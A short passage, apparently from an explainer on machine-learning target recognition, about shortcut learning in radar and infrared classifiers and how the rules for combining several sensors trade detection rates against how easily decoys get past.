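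Engineers could use the same mixed pairs as training examples, all labelled "decoy". Alternatively, they could train a separate classifier for each sensor and combine the outputs. A radar classifier that never receives infrared images cannot use heat as a shortcut, but it can still learn a shortcut from radar images. The radar and infrared classifiers could also both learn to recognise the test site.

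How a system combines its sensors' results matters as much as how many sensors it has. Suppose each of three sensors accepts 95 percent of real targets and their errors are independent. If all three must accept an object, the system accepts only 86 percent of real targets. Requiring any two raises this to 99 percent, but a decoy maker then has to get past only two sensors.
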